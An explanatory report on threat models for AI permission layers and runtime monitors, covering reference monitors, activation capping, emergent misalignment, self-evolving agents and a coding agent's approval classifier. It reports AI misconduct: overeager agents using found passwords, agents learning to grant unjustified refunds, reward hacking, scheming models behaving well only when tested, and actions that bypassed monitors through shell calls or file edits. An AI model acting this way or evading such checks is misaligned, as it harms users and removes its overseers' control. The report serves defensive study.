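# Threat models for behaviour-permission layers: careless users, adversaries and scheming models

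## What a behaviour-permission layer controls and whom it must withstand

A behaviour-permission layer is the part of an AI system that decides at run time which learned behaviours the system may load, which of them it may combine, and how far it may exceed what someone has permitted. It is needed because one developer now trains a general large language model and others attach add-ons, smaller pieces that change what the model does for a particular job. Engineers call the layer "runtime governance" or a "capability gate", among other names. Much of their work concerns agents, which are models that can call software tools and so delete files, send messages or make payments.

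For example, a clinic might run a base model on its own server and keep a store of twelve add-ons for it. Separate add-ons rewrite discharge letters in plain language, assign billing codes to diagnoses, look up patient records, send letters and prepare repeat prescriptions for a doctor to sign. Reception, the doctors and the billing office each work under a capability profile, the set of capabilities the clinic has switched on for them. The practice manager who sets this up is the operator, as distinct from the model's developer and the staff who use it. Some add-ons are adapters and the rest are skills, which affects what anyone can check.

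An adapter is a small set of extra weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's own weights unchanged. For a d × d weight matrix W, training produces two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and the model then runs with W + BA in place of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A clinic can therefore keep many adapters beside one model and swap them easily. An adapter file contains only numbers, so nobody can tell what it does by reading it, and the clinic has to run the adapter or trust its label.

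A skill is a bundle of written instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to perform a new kind of task. It changes what the model reads without changing the model's weights. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes that every skill carry a manifest declaring the capabilities it needs. These come from a short fixed list that includes reading files under a given path, reaching a named network host, deleting, publishing and paying. A person cannot tell for certain what a model will do with a skill just by reading it. Metere therefore treats a skill as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour, even if it is signed, because a signature shows only who endorsed it.

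### Loading, combining, exceeding

A loading decision determines whether a particular user may open a particular add-on at a given moment, such as whether a session at the reception desk may open the prescription skill. Metere proposes that the runtime, the program that runs the agent, make these decisions before it reads any outside text and then freeze the set of loaded add-ons for the session. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite an approved skill in place and so change what the approval covered.

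Permission to load each of two add-ons does not imply permission to run them together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the standard example for tool calls. An agent that is allowed to read a confidential document and to message an outsider can leak the document by doing one and then the other. The clinic's record-lookup and letter-sending skills could leak a patient's file in the same way. Tallam observes that existing authorisation software evaluates one request at a time and does not represent plans. Adapters interact inside the model. The system adds both changes to the same matrix, giving W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, so testing each adapter alone does not measure their combined effect. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of add-ons.

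When the running system exceeds its permissions, the layer need not refuse outright. Metere's scheme requires human approval for every irreversible action, such as sending an email, by a skill that nobody has verified. Once a trusted reviewer has attested that the skill stays within its manifest, the human is asked only about irreversible actions outside the manifest. Gradual drift needs a different measure, because behaviour can shift without any single action breaking a rule. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents at run time, records which tools an agent uses, and how often, while it pursues a given goal. It compares later behaviour with that baseline using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two frequency distributions differ. A persistent gap can lead to closer monitoring or human review, but does not by itself count as a violation.

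### Who or what may cause harm

A threat model specifies who or what may cause harm, what they can access and when, and what they know about the defence. It also sets a trust boundary between the components the defence relies on and those an adversary may alter.

A control can work against accidents and still fail against deliberate attacks. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on shared computers, traced their weakness to designers who had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain errors. Its second volume argues that the operating systems of the day gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. Anderson was answering the inference that an operating system ought to be secure because it must already protect users from one another's faulty programs.

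Careless users mean no harm. They use what their profile gives them (prompts, approvals, the choice of add-on) in the course of ordinary work, and most of them neither know nor care how the defence works. A receptionist might open the billing adapter to write a letter, or click "approve" for the fortieth time that morning without reading. Attentive users can go wrong too. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists, among the threats to its own agent runtime, a skill or plugin that widens what the agent can do beyond what the user expected. Behavioural drift, an unintended movement away from permitted behaviour, can happen without anyone's involvement. It affects only the model's own outputs and stored state, and may build up over a long conversation or arrive with an update of the base model. User mistakes and drift both occur independently of where the defence has gaps.

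A malicious operator has nearly every means of attack. They can edit the store and the permission list, replace the software that enforces them, and delete the logs, before or after deployment. They also know the whole defence because they installed it. In the clinic, this might be a practice manager who loads an adapter that biases billing codes towards more expensive diagnoses. Metere's guidelines forbid any switch that turns the checks off. This may help with an honest operator under pressure, but it does not stop a malicious one, who can replace the whole program.

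Outside attackers also act with intent, but they have no legitimate control over the system. They get in through material the system takes from elsewhere, such as a skill the clinic downloads, an adapter from a public repository, or a patient's document containing hidden instructions (prompt injection). A poisoned add-on does damage from the moment the system loads it, while an injected instruction can do damage at any point during use. These attackers may know nothing about the defence, have a complete copy of it, or fall anywhere in between. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack until it gets through.

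A scheming model pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this, or works against the controls on it. Whether "intent" is the right word for a model is disputed, but a threat model needs to assume only that failures will occur where the controls are weak rather than at random. The model can access everything its tools reach. It also writes material the defence may rely on, such as explanations of its actions, notes for later sessions and new skills. It is present at every step, including the tests, and may behave well only while it is being tested. Its knowledge of the defence depends on its training data and working context, and the operator cannot be sure how much it knows.

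### The reference monitor as a standard

To defend against malicious users, Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. For the clinic, the rows would be staff roles and the columns would be the twelve add-ons.

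Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must resist tampering, since anyone who can alter it can make it approve anything. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case. Hiring a team to attack the system is no substitute for this analysis, because the team may find some flaws but can't show that none remain.

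Few systems met the standard. On one Honeywell machine, a hardware register acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own memory. But most of the operating system's supervisor program ran without this check when acting for the user, e.g. to read or write a file. The supervisor itself did not meet the standard either. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

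The same requirements apply to AI systems with little change, and systems can fail them in the same ways. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats agents as operating systems and rules out placing the monitor in the prompt. A rule written there reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it. The check has to be outside the model, but that is not enough if the monitor is itself a language model, because it still reads text that the agent controls.

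It is hard to ensure that a permission layer is invoked for every action. Many layers inspect tool calls, and *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor in that position observes only the actions an agent declares. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the layer. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) encountered this problem with their own layer, AgentWarden, which examines each tool call in the model's response before the agent can execute it. On one agent runtime, shell commands went through a local component and returned real contents of the host's file system without producing a tool call for AgentWarden to examine. Sidik and Rokach remedied this by disabling local shell execution.

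AgentWarden first applies a set of fixed rules, then checks the calls that pass them with a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that Sidik and Rokach fine-tuned on 273 examples. A reviewer can read the rules, but nobody can test the classifier completely. The classifier is also far larger than Anderson's 300,000 instructions, though parameters and instructions are only loosely comparable.

Even a perfect reference monitor solves only part of the problem. Anderson assumed correct identification of users, physical protection, secure communications and working hardware. The monitor also enforces the list without checking whether its entries are sound, so if the clinic has approved a bad adapter, the monitor will load it every time. Someone or something has to judge the add-ons and actions themselves, and *Kairos* gives a reason to expect mistakes in those judgements. Whether an action is legitimate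 often depends on where a request came from and what its author intended, which a monitor can only approximate. A monitor that can only allow or block will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

### What a 5% miss rate is worth

Suppose the clinic's gate checks every request to load or combine add-ons and misses 5% of the bad ones. If staff make twenty accidental errors a year, about one gets through. The clinic could probably tolerate that, because nobody chose the error for its effect and whoever notices it can report it.

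Now let an attacker make twenty attempts, each with the same 5% chance. The probability that all of them fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The chance that at least one of the twenty accidents gets through is also 64%. The difference is that an accident that passes is one fault among many, whereas the attacker needs only one pass and has chosen the payload. The attacker can also keep trying. The chance of at least one pass is better than even after fourteen attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. To hold that chance to 5% over twenty attempts, the clinic would need a gate that misses about 0.26% of bad cases, roughly a twentieth of the original rate.

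The assumption that attempts are independent can fail in ways that help either the defender or the attacker. It helps the defender if the gate is deterministic and the attacker resubmits the same file, because twenty attempts then have no better chance than one. It also helps the defender if variants of a single idea all share the feature that the gate detects. But an attentive attacker learns something from each refusal, so later attempts do better than earlier ones. In the extreme case, the attacker has a copy of the gate, tests in private and submits only what passes. If the gate has a gap the attacker can find, the first submission succeeds and the clinic's log contains no refusals. The 5% figure measures how often bad cases from some test set get through the gaps, so it is weak evidence of how hard the gaps are to find.

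For this reason, a measured rate has to be interpreted alongside the cases used to measure it. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios and the logs of agent behaviour without searching for MI9's weak points. Putting the remaining 0.19% into the formula gives a 3.7% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts, but this is not a reliable estimate for an adversary who does search for them. Wang and colleagues leave adversarial evaluation to future work. Sidik and Rokach's results show how much a rate can vary with the type of attack. In one test, their layer, AgentWarden, blocked all 70 calls to the tool that runs shell commands. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark where hostile text arrives inside emails and files, attacks succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases without AgentWarden and in 88.9% with it. Sidik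 and Rokach explain that AgentWarden governs which tools an agent calls, while these attacks influence the model's reasoning through what the tools return.

### What four designs declare in and out of scope

None of the four designs above is presented as covering every threat, and their exclusions differ a good deal. MI9, which came out of the bank Barclays, focuses most on accident and drift. Wang and colleagues include goal drift, chains of tool calls that skip a required approval, privileges that grow through delegation, and failures of coordination between agents. The actors they list are the agents, their human overseers and the organisation's policy engine, with no attacker among them. They exclude compromise of the supply chain, so a malicious skill from a marketplace is out of scope.

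The other three designs address outside attackers. Metere names the publisher of a malicious skill and the writer of an injected instruction. Sidik and Rokach defend against injected requests for dangerous tools, escalation to tools that the task does not need, the spawning of further agents, and malicious skills. Tallam lists the most threats: hostile users, hostile content, compromised tools, rogue agents in a chain of delegation, and insiders who misuse elevated authority. Tallam's architecture decides on each action in one place, the "reasoning plane", and enforces the decision through network, identity, endpoint and data controls that a company already has. The evidence does not cover all of this. Tallam's implementation rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate more authority than the delegating party held, but it simulated the agent and the enforcement controls.

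The exclusions in these threat models matter most for operators. Tallam's insiders resemble malicious operators, and the architecture can hold them to the authority they have. But the reasoning plane lies inside the trust boundary, and Tallam concedes that its compromise would be catastrophic. Metere excludes any attacker who has taken over the signing key, the runtime program or the audit log's storage, all of which a clinic's operator would ordinarily control. Neither MI9's threat model nor AgentWarden's lists an operator as an adversary.

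These layers offer partial protection against a scheming model. Tallam deliberately leaves alignment to others and constrains actions regardless of what happens inside the model, so a scheming model could not exceed its authority but could do as it liked within it. Metere's threat model includes an agent that writes and registers its own skill, through error or manipulation. Metere also ran a test with agents in destructive roles, checking that every change to a set of files matched an approved log entry and that every approved entry matched a change. Across 27,000 runs, the check caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. But the test deliberately kept the gate's policy from the agents, and the test program planted the faults itself. A model that knew the policy could write false content into a file it had approval to edit, which Metere lists among the things the check cannot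 detect. AgentWarden reports neutralising 92 of 100 hostile tasks, but the layer blocked only 38 of them. The model itself refused the other 54, and a scheming model might not refuse them.

| Design | Accident and drift | Malicious operator | Outside attacker | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-plane architecture, Tallam | In part: over-broad access and altered workflows | In part: insiders, but not control of the reasoning plane | In scope | Actions beyond its authority only |
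| MI9, Wang and colleagues | In scope | Not listed | Supply chain excluded | Only what shows in event records |
| Skills as Verifiable Artifacts, Metere | In part: skills an agent writes in error | Excluded if the operator subverts keys, runtime or log | In scope for skills and injected text | In part: self-written skills; attacks on weights excluded |
| AgentWarden, Sidik and Rokach | In part: removes tools the task does not need | Not listed | In scope for tool calls and skills | Dangerous tool calls only; text excluded |

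None of the four threat models includes adapters. The designs control what an agent does through its tools, or which skills it loads. Any of them might stop the clinic's billing skill from deleting a file, if the deletion passed through the layer. But if an adapter consistently introduced small errors into the model's summaries of patient records, no forbidden action would occur, and a doctor would read the inaccurate summaries.

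## Accidental drift: holding a model's persona within a measured range

A layer that inspects only tool calls gives no warning when the character of a model's answers changes. An operator who runs the model on their own machine can also bound its internal state while it generates text. Developers train chat models to answer in the persona, or character, of a helpful and harmless assistant. In some conversations the models slip out of this persona without anyone intending it, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call persona drift in *The Assistant Axis*. Their remedy, activation capping, bounds the model's internal state to limit how far it can move from the Assistant persona.

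### Locating the Assistant

A model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Each layer adds to these numbers, and their values at any point are the model's activations there. If we treat the list as a vector h, and a trait corresponds to a direction v of length 1, then the dot product h·v, called the projection of h onto v, measures how strongly the trait is present.

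Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, that corresponds to being the Assistant. They wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) for each of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, including one about how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from the full role-play responses into one vector and those from the partial role-play responses into another, provided there were at least ten responses of that kind. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

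The default Assistant's vector came from the same questions under neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", or under none. The Assistant Axis at each layer is then

axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors).

Dividing the axis by its length gives the unit vector v. Activations with a high projection onto v resemble the Assistant's, and those with a low projection resemble the average of the other characters.

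Any two averages define a line, so this construction alone does not show that the axis is important in the model. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant near the evaluators and consultants. The axis points in a similar direction to this component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 would mean identical directions). Pushing activations along the axis also changes behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed in China. With its activations pushed away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

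### Capping the projection

Activation capping checks the projection at every token. If h·v is at least some threshold τ, the activations stay as they are. If it is lower, the cap adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ:

h ← h + max(0, τ − h·v) v.

Suppose τ = 4. For a token with a projection of 2.5, the shortfall is 1.5, so the cap adds 1.5v. Since v has length 1, this raises the projection by 1.5, to 4. For a token with a projection of 5, the maximum of 0 and −1 is 0, so nothing changes. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same in both cases. The "cap" therefore sets a minimum for the projection. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to every token, so adding 1.5v would also raise the second token's projection from 5 to 6.5.

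To choose τ, Lu and colleagues examined the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and others from assigned personas, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving benchmark performance. It is also close to the Assistant's mean projection, which makes it a natural choice but implies that the cap adjusts a fair share of ordinary responses. The cap's effect on capability therefore needs checking.

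Capping a single layer had little useful effect, probably because later layers keep adding to the residual stream and can pull the projection down again. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Lu and colleagues ran the capping experiments on only these two models.

### Which conversations drift, and what the cap changed

To find out when drift occurs, Lu and colleagues had a frontier model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. Projections stayed within the Assistant's usual range when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same in all three models tested, regardless of which of three frontier models played the user. The messages that led to low projections pressed the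 model to reflect on its own workings, asked it to describe experiences, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed distress. In the clinic, an add-on for talking with anxious patients would be more exposed to drift than the billing add-on.

The latest message mattered most. Its text alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Practical questions can also bring the model back, as they did in one test conversation with Qwen.

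A low projection makes harmful answers more likely but does not guarantee them. In another experiment, the first turn put the model into one of the 275 roles and the second asked a harmful question. The first turn's projection correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, with an absolute value between 0.39 and 0.52. The roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. First-turn responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers.

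The main numerical test of the cap used deliberate attacks called persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, while the same kind of request without a jailbreak succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts, the cap cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. Lu and colleagues report no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. However, they chose the layers and the threshold by comparing settings on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

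The evidence on drift itself comes from a few conversations replayed with the same user messages and only the cap added. In one, Qwen without the cap assured a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were "touching the edges of something real", even after the user mentioned worried relatives. The capped model hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama without the cap endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version treated the same messages as signs of serious distress. The cap was meant to prevent these failures, but a real user would have replied differently to the capped model, and a handful of conversations is too few to estimate a failure rate.

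A model's persona may also be less stable during coding than 15-turn conversations suggest. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest of which had thousands of steps. They copied each session at various points and asked the copy a side question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than their control on a four-point scale (0 to 3) of assistant-like manner. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, tested with a single model, the average gap was 0.165 according to the main judge but 0.037 according to the consensus of five judges. The behaviour is also mild, since stating a preference for a programming language is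 harmless.

Ding and colleagues took Qwen 3 32B in its drifted state and added a vector along the Assistant Axis at layer 32. The projection recovered as they added more of it, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. The experiment doesn't test the cap, because it used constant steering at one layer, outside the range that the cap uses, but it does show that restoring the projection doesn't necessarily restore the behaviour. A text reminder of about 78 tokens worked better and brought nearly all the models back to an assistant-like manner, though control experiments suggest that it acts as a general reset rather than a specific correction for drift.

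### Why accidents are the easier case

The cap suits unintended drift because nobody is trying to get around it. A distressed user may draw the model out of character, but has no reason to look for a way of doing so that keeps the projection high. The cap also works on every token without requiring a decision from anyone, which helps with users who would click through a warning. An operator could measure how often the cap fails in ordinary conversations and use that rate as a reasonable estimate for similar conversations later.

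The jailbreak result shows that the cap also gives some protection against people who mean harm, at least when their attack works by changing the persona. But the prompts came from a dataset that predates the cap, and nobody had revised them to defeat it. Even so, a 60% cut from the baselines above would leave them succeeding roughly 26% to 35% of the time. At 26%, five independent attempts have a 1 − 0.74^5 ≈ 78% chance of at least one success.

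A malicious operator who can edit the weights does not need a clever prompt to get around the cap. The cap is a small piece of code that runs alongside the model, so the operator can delete it, lower τ or replace v with a harmless vector. They could also try to fine-tune the model to give harmful answers with a high projection onto v, in which case the cap would run as designed but change nothing.

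An outside attacker can search for prompts that produce harm while the projection stays above τ. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and the cap constrains one of them at each capped layer. In one replayed conversation, the capped Qwen still took on the role of a broker who facilitates insider trading, although it refused the harmful requests or redirected them to ethical alternatives. Persona and harmful behaviour can therefore vary separately, and an attacker would try to get harmful behaviour without a change in persona.

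Researchers have tested related defences against adaptive attackers, with mixed results. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a steering defence that switches on when a detector fires. On the main measure, it gave no benefit against an attacker who adapted to it, because the adapted attacks got past the detector. On a second measure, an always-on version kept the attacks' success rate at 2.3%. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tests another steering defence and reports that optimised attacks raised the success rate from 7.1% to 15.5%, still well below the rate for the undefended model. The persona cap is also conditional, but it is triggered by the same quantity it corrects. To avoid triggering it, an attacker has to keep the model looking like the Assistant along the axis. This could make attacks considerably harder, but there appears to be no published measurement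 of how much harder.

Capping can be applied to other directions. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found a direction in Qwen3.5-27B associated with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by gaming the way it is marked. Here the unwanted behaviour lies at the high end, so they limit the projection from above:

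h ← h − max(0, h·v − τ) v.

Meek and colleagues report a significant reduction in reward hacking on coding tasks, without a comparable loss of coherence or capability. An operator could in principle run several such caps together, each with its own labelled examples. Meek and colleagues also caution against training a model against a monitor of this kind, because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. It is even more doubtful that a persona bound would constrain a scheming model, since such a model might behave like a perfect assistant throughout.

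### Drift that enters through fine-tuning

Training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject it was meant to teach. In 2025, Betley and colleagues named one form of this "emergent misalignment". Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated matters. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Secure code did not produce it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The author's intentions, as implied by the data, seem to have mattered more than the code. A clinic might run the same risk by accident if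 it trained an adapter on bad medical advice from unchecked records.

Estimates differ on how common this is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that it occurs across model families and sizes, even with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions, which made a threefold difference in the original study.

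The problem can also survive an attempt to fix it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but they returned on two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the insecure-code data. An operator who tested the model only in its usual setting would have approved it.

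There is some evidence that emergent misalignment involves the persona. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in activations. The differences from four unrelated domains fell in largely overlapping subspaces (sets of a few directions). Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

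This makes a bound on persona look promising, but it is not a close test of the Assistant Axis cap. Nadaf intervened during training, on a different set of directions, and the intervention also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. After training, three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights failed. All the results come from one author's work on one model.

A cap on one direction might also work for some fine-tunes and fail for others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. The operator measures v and τ on the model before fine-tuning, but an adapter changes the activations, so the clinic would need to recheck both for each adapter it loads, perhaps alongside tools that make a fine-tuned model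 report its own behaviours. No one appears to have published a test of the persona cap on an emergently misaligned model.

### Agents that change themselves

An agent can also drift while its weights stay fixed, because it saves material from past tasks and consults it later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves in this way. One coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. Nobody put anything malicious into its memory. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a safety benchmark. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

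An agent with memory can also learn the wrong lesson from success. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. The seven models they tested took actions that fitted the history but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without memory, they never did. The cases were designed to tempt the models, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. However, the error also arose without a designed history, in a simulated customer-service run of 100 rounds. The agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety fell sharply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which an agent stores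 its successful runs, retrieves those that resemble a new task and applies their strategies too broadly.

Tools that agents build for themselves bring a similar problem. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to build a tool, and the second called for the same tool in a riskier setting. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these, the tool itself was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. One agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

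A harmless-looking change to a system's workflow can reduce safety. After 20 rounds of automatic optimisation for coding performance, one system's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts and combined them, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, which were more dangerous when the request was harmful.

Simple remedies only partly helped. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 designed cases, a similar instruction reduced unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

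There appears to be no published test of the persona cap on agents like these either, and the cap may have little to correct. An agent that hands out unjustified refunds can remain polite, helpful and in character as the Assistant, so its projection could stay high. MI9 compares tool use with an earlier baseline, which has a better chance of catching the problem because refunds leave a record. However, it looks for a persistent gap, and a sudden change could do a good deal of damage before one is detected. A permission layer could act earlier if it treated each stored strategy or self-made tool as a new add-on, as Metere does with skills an agent writes for itself, and required approval before the agent loaded it again. Shao and colleagues propose something similar for tools, with a scan when the agent creates one and a second check at each reuse, but they did not test it.

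## Careless users: Claude Code's move from approval prompts to a classifier

Asking a person to approve a new tool or a stored strategy helps only if the person reads the request. The best-measured case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before doing either, so a user who approved requests without reading them left the agent with almost no check.

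Users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, and 97% in August according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are routine. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either switched the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do nearly anything on the machine. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

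Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March, gives the approval decision to a language model acting as a classifier. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions configured for US health-privacy law still start with manual prompts, so a clinic using that configuration would depend on its staff to read the prompts.

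### What the classifier judges

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might take a harmful action. The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would accept, e.g. by using a password it found. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, e.g. by deleting a shared resource that it took for its own. The third is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it was not seeing in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing. Anthropic argues that blocking a dangerous action is the right defence whatever the cause.

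Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without going through the classifier. It allows these edits because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends any user permission rule that it recognises as broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run.

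To judge an action, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool outputs, because they could contain injected instructions. The classifier checks the action against more than twenty rules, on matters such as destroying data or sending it outside, and considers whether the user authorised it. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches from a shared server, the classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

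The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons before it decides. A blocked agent is told why and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

### What 52 cases can settle

In March, Anthropic reported its own figures for three samples. The last column gives Wilson intervals calculated from those figures.

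| Sample | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use by removing most of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

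A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074,

or 9.4% to 29.7%. The true rate could plausibly be one in eleven or nearly one in three. The interval also covers only the luck of the draw. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

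In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which did not amount to permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier, but that is poor evidence of consent if the user approved it by reflex. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

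Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that whether it is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched all checks off, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully.

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder material. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files and so bypassed the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect through such edits. These bypasses violate Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.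 Of the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

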